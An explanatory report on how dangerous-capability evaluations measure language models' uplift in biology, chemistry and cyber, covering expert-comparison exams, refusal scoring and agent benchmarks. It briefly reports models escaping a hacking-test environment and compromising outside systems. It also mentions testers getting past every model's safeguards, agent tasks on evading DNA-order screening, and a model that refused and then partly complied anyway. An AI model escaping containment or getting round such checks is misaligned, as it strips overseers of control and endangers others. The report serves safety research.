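# Where Large Language Models Already Help With Dangerous Tasks, and Where They Still Fall Short of Humans

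## What it means for a model to help with harm

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could materially help someone cause serious harm. Most of them concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from vast amounts of text and produce text, computer code and plans on request. A model that can help a chemist fix a failed reaction may also help a poisoner, and one that finds software flaws can help either a network's owner or an intruder. Governments, AI companies and independent research groups therefore test new models and publish some of the results.

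Most tests fall into a few domains. In biology, evaluators ask whether a model could help someone acquire, make or alter a dangerous pathogen. Chemistry tests concern toxic agents, which have had less attention than pathogens, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments. Cybersecurity tests cover finding weaknesses in software and breaking into networks. Persuasion and fraud tests measure whether machine-written messages change people's minds or trick them into handing over money or passwords.

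A few organisations do most of the published testing. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 of them. Its American counterpart, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, tests models and writes guidance for developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta test their own models and summarise the results when they release them. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied whether models help teams plan biological attacks. SecureBio, another non-profit, works on biological risk. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, outside testers depend on the companies for access, which varies between developers, and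 the companies often set the scope of the tests.

### Capability, uplift and the released product

People who call a model dangerous may mean what it can do alone, what a person can do with it, or what the product as sold allows. These can differ widely for the same model.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause serious harm, whether or not the released product permits its use. Evaluators commonly measure it without a human user, by giving the model a question or task, often with tools such as web search or a command line, and scoring the result. They also refine the prompts and tools to get the best performance they can, since a determined attacker would do the same. What a model does alone can matter in its own right. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts an example. In July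 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. No malicious user had asked for the intrusion, so a study of how well people perform with a model would have missed it.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A very capable model may give little uplift, for example when it perfectly answers a question that any textbook answers. A model that cannot finish a long project alone may still give a lot of uplift by getting a person past the one point where they were stuck.

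Companies train models to refuse certain requests and put filters around them, so an ordinary user may get only a refusal from a model with a dangerous capability. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute have found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, though for some kinds of request the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so users can remove many of its safeguards, which largely closes the gap between what the model can do and what the released product allows. For this reason, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, recommends that developers consider testing a model both with and without its safeguards.

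Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so two reports of it may have measured different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use the term. RAND researchers apply it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the British institute reserves it for harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

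### Better than what?

How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker would use without it. Suppose 60 of 100 people complete a planning exercise with a model. If only 5 in 100 complete it with pencil and paper, the model adds 55 percentage points. If 50 in 100 complete it with a search engine and some textbooks, the model adds 10. If a hired specialist succeeds 90% of the time, someone who can afford the specialist gains no accuracy from the model, though it may still save money or time. Each comparison is valid for a different kind of attacker.

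The usual baseline is the internet, because nearly everyone has it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines a model's marginal risk as the risk it adds beyond tools already available, including older AI models. Counting older models makes sense when deciding whether to release one more model, but it can hide a trend. If four successive models each raise success by a fifth over the one before, they roughly double it in total, though no single release looks alarming. It has also become harder to keep AI out of the internet baseline, because search engines now show AI-written answers and members of a control group may secretly use a chatbot.

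A trial with untrained users may understate what a practised user could do with a model. In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, many researchers said that participants given an AI used it less than expected. Some did not know, for instance, that they could upload photographs of their experiments for advice. Others relied on it too heavily and forgot that they could still search the web.

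Results can also be easy to misread when they are reported as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The UK AI Security Institute found that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used leading models as for people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%, which is a large improvement but 2.7 times the internet group's rate, not 4.7 times.

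### Novices, experts and states

CSIS pictures harm as a gate at the top of a ladder, with rungs such as training, money, equipment and accomplices. People start with some rungs in place, and AI adds some of the missing ones, though an explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges. A novice may lack nearly every rung. A trained scientist may only need help outside their speciality, or help working faster. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so it gains little from explanations, but it also has the laboratories and materials to act on good technical advice.

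Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on this idea for one narrow scenario, in which a hypothetical AI system coaches its users through laboratory work and planning. The figures are assumptions about the share of each group able to make a virus in a laboratory.

| Group | Without the coach | With the coach | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
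| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 |

The PhDs gain the most in percentage points, while the graduates gain the most relative to where they started. Righetti also assumes the world has about 150,000 such PhDs and 20 million such graduates, so the coach would add some 30,000 capable PhDs and 2 million capable graduates. Almost none of them would want to cause an epidemic, and Righetti's model treats intent as a separate factor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or makes novices able to cause harm. Part of that disagreement comes from which of these measures people use.

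### A project in five steps

Causing serious harm usually takes a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. For example, a hypothetical project might have five steps, all of which must succeed.

| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All five | 1.35% | about 4.6% |

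The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. The model makes success 3.4 times as likely, but the project still fails more than 95 times in 100. Further progress on the first three steps would change little, because even if the model made them certain, the overall chance of success could not exceed 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. Doubling the chance of success at step 5 alone, from 0.2 to 0.4, would double the overall chance. A test that covers only the first three steps would show a model close to the maximum score but miss the later steps, where the project is most likely to fail.

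If the chance of success at step 5 is zero, perhaps because the person cannot get a necessary material, the overall chance is zero with or without the model. Gains at other steps then make no difference, unless another route avoids step 5. A model that raises the chance at a step above zero is therefore especially important, because it makes an impossible project possible.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same multiplication for cyberattacks. It estimates the chance of success at each step, first without AI and then with it, and each chance is conditional on success at the previous steps. The invented example assumes for simplicity that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. In real projects this is seldom true, because the same skill or money helps with several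 steps. If half of all people can complete each of two steps, a quarter complete both when the steps are independent, but half do when the same people succeed at each. A model can also lower the average success rate at the late steps without making anyone worse at them, because it may help less able people get through the early ones.

The example also counts only one attempt. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes between a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to target richer or better-defended victims. With 100 attempts a year, the five-step project would succeed an average of 1.35 times without the model and 4.6 times with it. If the model also doubled the number of attempts, the average would exceed nine. The number of attempts may matter more than their quality in fraud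 and hacking, where one person can try thousands of times.

### The case for measuring people

Testing a model alone is fast and cheap, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is insufficient because misuse involves a person using the model. The paper finds the same gap in two other common methods. Human raters judge whether an answer looks harmful but do not try to use it. Red-teamers, experts who try to provoke harmful output, tend to stop once they get it, without checking whether anyone could act on it or could have found the same information with a web search.

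Their remedy is an experiment with three conditions: people with their ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people with the model. The model-only condition is there to catch a particular confusion. If people with the model score no higher than the model alone, they may simply have passed its answer along. Vaccaro and colleagues then define an uplift ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it),

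so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold gain. In the public studies they collected, the reported ratios ran from 0.94 to 2.5, and four of the nine entries came with no figures from which to compute one.

The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. If experts succeed 40% of the time unaided, their ratio can never exceed 2.5, however good the model, so they would never trigger an alarm set at 5. When nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that warrants the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, this may be luck. If the true unaided success rate is 5%, ten people will all fail about 60% of the time. Reporting the two success rates alongside the ratio avoids most of these problems.

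Researchers disagree more sharply about how strong the statistics should be. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect at the conventional 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a much stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which makes a real effect easier to miss in a trial of the same size. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for such studies in favour of closely describing how AI changes what people do. Such description is valuable for finding out why a model helps, but trial size matters a great deal when deciding whether to release one. Two of the studies on Vaccaro's list had eight and ten people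 per condition, and "no significant difference" between groups that small is weak reassurance.

Human trials have limits that a larger sample cannot remove. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safe stand-in tasks, and nobody has established how well success at these tasks predicts success at building a weapon. Each result is also specific to the model, participants and task in the trial, and the model may be out of date by the time the analysis is finished.

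### What each kind of evidence can answer

To limit cost, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with automated tests, because a model that fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the hard one. Passing is much less conclusive and calls for slower, more realistic testing. Murray and colleagues base their estimates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that evaluators can rerun on every new model. They consider uplift studies more comprehensive but expensive and quickly obsolete, and reports of real incidents still too scarce for statistical analysis. They also note that the leading companies' own safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but do not measure the resulting risk of harm.

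| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Exams in biology and chemistry | Does the model match specialists on written questions? |
| Agent tests and simulated networks | Can the model carry a long task through with tools and no human help? |
| Trials with people at a computer | Do people solve problems or write plans better with the model than with the internet? |
| Trials in a laboratory | Does the advantage survive physical work, which also takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down? |
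| Persuasion and fraud experiments | Do messages from a model change what people believe or do? |
| Records of misuse | What have real offenders tried, and how far did they get? |
| Forecasts and expert judgement | How likely is a harm that has rarely or never happened? |

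## Biology and chemistry exams scored against human experts

Models and specialists can answer the same written exam questions, so their scores can be compared directly. Such exams also account for a large share of the biology testing that AI companies publish. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that automatically graded question sets make up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Older exams mostly test textbook facts, while newer ones cover problems that scientists usually solve through experience, such as why an experiment failed.

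### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical advice of this kind. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the test's users. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other virologists reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 include an image. The test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

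A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Four to ten statements follow, and the test-taker must select every true one and no false one. There is no partial credit, so finding three of four true statements earns the same as finding none. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, writes the rule as

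Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selected. The term 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ] equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they do not.

Guessing almost never works under this all-or-nothing rule, since seven statements allow 128 selections. The rule also turns modest differences in knowledge into large differences in score. Suppose every question had seven statements and a test-taker judged each one independently. Someone who judged 80% of statements correctly would score 0.8⁷, or 21%, while someone who judged 91% correctly would score 52%. These scores are close to the real ones for the average expert and a leading model in early 2026, respectively. The statements in a real question are not independent, but the gap in knowledge may still be smaller than the gap in scores.

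For the human baseline, 36 virologists answered questions that SecureBio had matched to their stated areas of expertise. They could use the internet, and they scored 22.1% on average.

### Scores in 2026

The first results, published in 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from February 2024, had already beaten the median expert. Anthropic reported that its Claude models went from below the experts to well above them within a year. In RAND's 2025 benchmarking of biological knowledge, leading models scored near or above expert level on several exams.

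In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also gave it three companion exams. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. Both ask test-takers to select every true statement. World-Class Biology asks for written answers to questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, and graders check each answer against a list of required points and errors to avoid.

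OpenAI's later models have scored higher on most of these exams. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come mainly from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and those for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which summarises SecureBio's tests. The last column gives the best result among 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared in November 2026.

| Exam | Human experts | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | GPT-6 Astra, September | Best open-weight model, November |
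|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | mean 22.1% | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% | 56.4% |
| Molecular biology | median below 33% | 56.2% | about 60% | not given | 59.3% |
| Human pathogens | median below 31% | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| World-Class Biology | mean below 14% | 53.2% | about 68% | 61.6% | 47.9% |

The open-weight virology score is not strictly comparable with the others in its row. SecureBio revised the exam in July 2026, cutting it to 279 questions, and Reflection AI used only the 107 of those that need no image. Experts averaged 21.1% on that subset. The revision changed GPT-6 Astra's score only slightly, to 57.7%.

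Differences of a few points between models mean little. SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 59%, but the version tested in April scored 53.2%. A more reliable finding is that all 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference on the molecular biology and human pathogen exams, so anyone can now download a model with this level of written knowledge. Progress among the leading closed models has become less even. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models" and no distinct jump in biological capability.

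On at least one biology exam, a leading model still trails strong specialists. OpenAI rewrote 108 questions from a public set called ProtocolQA. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted, and the test-taker must say how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the exam, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. On a similar exam built from unpublished procedures, it scored 48.4%, above the threshold of 36.4% from 12 scientists. Ho and Berg doubt that inserted errors resemble the ones people make in practice, and they note that a real user could look up the correct version of a published procedure. Even so, the model's mixed results suggest that success on one troubleshooting exam does not show mastery of troubleshooting in general.

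### How 52% can beat every expert

GPT-5.5 scored 52%, so it got nearly half the questions wrong. It still ranked at the 100th percentile, meaning no expert did better, because the experts found the questions so hard, even in their own specialities.

SecureBio calculates a model's percentile as the share of experts it beat, comparing it with each expert on the questions that expert answered. This can give a different result from comparing overall scores. Among the experts, a score of 30.8% was at the 78th percentile, and OpenAI rounds this to 31% as a threshold for strong human performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole exam, above that threshold, but beat only 75% of the experts when compared on the same questions.

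GPT-5.5 came first in a group of 36, but a virologist outside that group might have beaten it. Scores based on few questions also depend heavily on luck. On World-Class Biology, one expert who answered only two questions outscored the model.

The experts also worked alone, whereas laboratory scientists usually take a puzzling result to colleagues. The exam's official answers are themselves the agreed view of several virologists. SecureBio interprets the results to mean that models have absorbed scattered advice from papers, forums and patents, and so predict what experts would agree on better than most individual experts do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has funded a comparison with groups of virologists working together, which would be a fairer test of whether a model can replace a well-staffed laboratory. An individual expert is already a demanding standard for judging how well a model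 can help someone who has no colleagues to ask.

Using agreement as the answer key makes high scores harder to interpret. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer. As scores rise, such questions make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and it becomes harder to tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong.

### What to do with refusals

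Models often refuse to answer questions about dangerous viruses, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Evaluators can score refusals in three ways. If a model answers c out of N questions correctly and refuses r, counting refusals as errors gives a score of c/N. Excluding them gives c/(N − r), which SecureBio calls refusal-corrected accuracy. Counting them as correct gives an upper bound of (c + r)/N.

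OpenAI publishes the first and third of these for GPT-6 Astra. The second follows from them if every refusal originally scored zero. The right-hand column shows results on a private exam of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

| Treatment of refusals | Virology Capabilities Test | Tacit knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
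| Count as wrong | 55.8% | 63.3% |
| Leave out | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Count as right | 63.1% | 90.0% |

The choice of scoring method hardly matters on the virology exam, since all three scores are far above the experts'. It does matter on the tacit knowledge exam, where the expert baseline is 80% and GPT-6 Astra fails by the first method but passes by the other two. Counting refusals as right also makes a more cautious model appear more capable. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training, not to new ability.

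Leaving refusals out of the score works well when there are few of them, but is unreliable when there are many. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human pathogen exam, which has only about 100 questions. Its refusal-corrected score was higher than GPT-5.5's, but was based on only a handful of answers. Those questions were probably not a random sample, because a model is most likely to answer the ones that look least dangerous. SecureBio marks such results with a warning on its charts. Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers on three of the four exams, so some of the open-weight scores may be too low.

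A better solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers sometimes give SecureBio a "railfree" version, which has no filters or trained tendency to refuse. With the public version, a different model may answer some of the exam questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the released Fable 5 passed requests on virology and toxicology to another model, Opus 5. An outsider who gave the public version a virology exam would have been grading Opus 5 for much of it.

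### The British exams and the shortage of chemistry results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed two exams, one in biology and one in chemistry. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on designing experiments, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. AISI keeps the exams private, which helps keep the answers out of models' training data but stops outsiders from checking the questions. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the human experts held PhDs or had equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

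In 2022 the best models scored about 40% below the experts in biology. They overtook them at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 the leading model was about 60% ahead, with roughly 61% of questions correct. Models also overtook the chemists, but by a smaller margin. The institute describes chemistry as catching up, but part of the difference between the subjects arises because it reports model scores relative to those of the experts. A model that answered 61% of the questions correctly on both exams would be 60% ahead of the biologists and only 27% ahead of the chemists, because the chemists scored higher on their exam than the biologists did on theirs.

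Apart from that one chemistry exam, there is little public evidence about chemistry. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in a single risk category and uses biology results to rate the whole category. It gives priority to biological tests because it considers a biological attack potentially more severe. GPT-6 Astra's "High" rating therefore covers chemistry as well, although the four SecureBio exams behind it are all about biology.

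Reflection AI published scores for the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of 408 four-option questions on which guessing would score 25%. The models it compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, but it gives no human score. It did not let the models reason before answering and recorded only which of the letters A to D each model gave the highest probability of coming next, which may have lowered the scores. Ho and Berg compare the questions to a science quiz and suggest that this is because the benchmark's designers mainly wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. The published results show that models can answer many questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, but they don't include a chemistry equivalent of the virology exam, in which practising chemists and models would try to rescue the same failed experiment.

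### Epoch AI's criticism and the replies

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs build weapons. Like the U.S. AI Safety Institute, they trusted low scores more than high ones. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

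Ho and Berg complained partly that models had already reached the top of most public exams. They made an exception for the Virology Capabilities Test, which they considered much more informative than its rivals because it concentrates on practical virology. Anthropic had described that exam as saturated once its model beat the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed because the highest score at the time was only 43.8%. An exam can still distinguish between models after they have all passed the human baseline, and the virology exam probably still does, since the best score in September 2026 was 57.8%.

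Ho and Berg also found that companies reported many of their private tests too vaguely to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, for example, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company's threshold for concern was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy keeps dangerous details from spreading, but they argue that this cannot explain why a company would omit the scoring range.

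Test builders have since done a fair amount to answer this point. Two SecureBio researchers helped write the STREAM reporting standard, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to check what three of the most detailed company reports included and left out. In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard of its scores for models from nine companies, all run with identical settings. This partly addresses another problem Ho and Berg had raised, that readers seldom learn how one company's model performs on another company's test. Most of the questions remain private, so outsiders still have to trust the builders' account of what they measure.

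The harder objection is that exams miss physical obstacles. Some sceptics stress manual skill, which people acquire by practice and written questions cannot test. Others stress the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. Ho and Berg take both points seriously but think they can be overstated, since virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to a laboratory. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio researcher, reports that a team tested AI-written procedures in real laboratories and confirmed that they worked. This is some evidence that written ability carries over to laboratory work, but it does not show whether a beginner could have followed the instructions.

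SecureBio acknowledges that the link between exam scores and real-world risk "remains an open question". A high score on its virology exam shows that good advice is available to someone who can ask for it. The score doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, because all the techniques in the exam are standard methods that researchers use every day. The UK institute similarly calls knowledge "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives.

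Asking for advice is part of the skill. In the exam, a virologist has already noticed which details matter, described them accurately and offered a short list of possible explanations. A beginner with a failed experiment has to notice and describe those details alone, and may not recognise that anything has gone wrong. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner as far as the problems in the exam, which are the ones where beginners most need an expert. This is plausible, but testing it requires people as well as models, as in the trials where novices took some of these exams with a model's help.

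People who could use a model's advice do not always seek it. After the exam, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their own performance would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but all those asked said they did not currently use language models in their work.

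## AI agents tested on laboratory planning and data

Besides answering questions about experiments, a scientist has to find data, write software to analyse it, interpret the results and decide what to do next. Language models can do much of this as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or web search. Most agent tests in biology measure only this computer work, which the agent does without human help.

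An agent usually has to produce something, such as a program or a design, rather than answer exam questions. As it works, it can look things up, run its own code and correct its mistakes. Some tests use software to check the product, which is fast and consistent but works only if someone can specify in advance what a correct product looks like. Other tests use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that specialists write for each task. A rubric can cover open-ended work, but the score then depends on what the specialists thought a good answer should contain.

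### Agents against specialists

SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or ABC-Bench, checks agents' work automatically. Its three tasks are all steps towards assembling a long piece of DNA. The agent designs shorter pieces that will join together, programs a laboratory robot to join them, and tries to get a design past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) ran eight models ten times on each task. They also paid biologists to attempt the tasks without AI, allowing up to five hours per task. The biologists had PhDs or equivalent experience and had programmed in Python for at least two years.

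| Task | Experts' mean score | Number of experts | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% | 12 | 70% | 100% |
| Getting past screening | 22% | 13 | 39% | 78% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 9 | 51% | 100% |

The model scores leave out refusals. On the screening task, three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%, so that row covers only the other four. Every model with a score beat the median expert, including two open-weight models.

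The median expert was a low standard, however. The published averages and percentiles imply that seven of the 12 experts scored close to zero on the DNA design task, while the other five scored about 75% or more. Scores on the screening task were split in much the same way. Experts who produced a working solution did about as well as many of the models, so the models' main advantage was that they nearly always produced one.

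Part of the models' advantage came from the test format. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biologists normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand, not by writing a Python program, and that some experts made coding errors. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the screening task as the more informative comparison for biosecurity, because it required creativity and the experts were most competitive there. The models also did worst on this task, the only one of the three without a published procedure.

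SecureBio tested the robot task in a real laboratory, using an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, sent it webcam pictures and passed on any error messages. The model usually fixed an error in one revision, and all three attempts produced the correct DNA. It had done worse in simulation, where it did not always check its work. The experiment was an easy case because it used a commercial kit with its own test DNA. Still, it suggests that a person who just passes on error messages can make an agent more reliable.

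A companion test, ABLE, has nine tasks in which an agent uses specialised AI tools to design proteins, but expert scores exist for only three of them. Refusals also make the results hard to interpret. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often refused and then did part of the task anyway. On one ABLE task it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks, so a high refusal rate does not always mean that a user gets no help. GPT-5.6 Sol later had the best results on every ABLE task it attempted, but refused the highest-level planning. SecureBio's specialists questioned that model at length and found it useful for expert work, but SecureBio concluded that it still needed human input because of its limits in "judgement and perspective".

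The newest results are strong, but scores are no longer rising steadily. In SecureBio's tests on a harder version of the screening task, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% with its safeguards removed, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request.

### Protein design in the laboratory

Most of these tests are done only on computers, but OpenAI has also had proteins made and tested. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models usually do this work.

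In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. According to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, 18 of the 35 bound to one target and only one bound to the hardest. If OpenAI divided the designs evenly among the targets, the success rate for each target ranged from under 2% to about 28%.

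*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the 10.9% with the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, reported in their original paper. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments. The general-purpose model also had help from specialised models, which supplied the amino acid sequences for its structures and chose which candidates to test.

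The models did better when they had an existing protein to work from. They redesigned the binding regions of small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound to the target. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies (66%) could still bind.

On a computer test of building proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's best model, which is internal, succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. According to OpenAI, the models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence and may have memorised some of the benchmark answers. Binding is also only an early step, because a useful protein must be stable, specific and biologically active as well.

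A general-purpose model can therefore do a substantial part of a specialist's design work. A company with a laboratory still had to make hundreds of proteins and find the one in nine that worked.

### Raw data and the next experiment

Agents have more trouble when the evidence is messy. OpenAI built BioBasicsBench to test this with 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

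*LifeSciBench*, an earlier and larger test by Liu, Ho and colleagues, covers a wider range of research work, including troubleshooting and deciding what to do next. This OpenAI and Tacit Labs project contains 750 research tasks collected from specialists. According to LabCritics, OpenAI's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of them, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. It was produced by Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce laboratory data for AI developers. For each decision, the agent received the records that existed at the time and had to commit to a next step. Its answer was then compared with what the laboratory had concluded and decided, using a rubric of 20 to 22 criteria.

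GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, though Astra took a median of five minutes per task and Opus took 35. The other three agents met between 18.4% and 29.6%. Across all five, the success rate depended heavily on what a criterion required.

| What the criterion asked for | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% |
| Reconstruct or explain an analysis | 38% |
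| Bring evidence together | 31% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% |

None of the agents met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, the records showed a strong early signal in dying cells, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to test this but ranked it second.

Reilly and colleagues suspected that the agents already had the knowledge they needed. They gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each of five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. The hints pointed to evidence in the records without stating the answer. For the dying cells, the hint was to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a factor that was merely present. Astra then got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

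The gain probably overstates the effect of the hints. Reilly and colleagues ran each task only once with a hint and once without, and they chose decisions that Astra had failed. Astra may have failed some of these by chance and would have got them right on a second attempt without a hint. The hints also contained much of the judgement that the test was meant to measure. An experienced supervisor might well give such advice, but a beginner would often not know what to point out. If the result holds up, a specialist could get much more out of the same agent than a novice.

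LabBench also has only 20 tasks, so the 95% interval for Astra's score of 41% runs from 34% to 48%. The test has no human scores, so 41% could be better or worse than a working biologist would do. On SecureBio's virology exam, for example, 52% was enough to beat every expert. Gamow Labs reworked tasks that a model could pass easily, which lowers scores. The rubric counts the laboratory's actual decision as correct, although another competent laboratory might have chosen differently.

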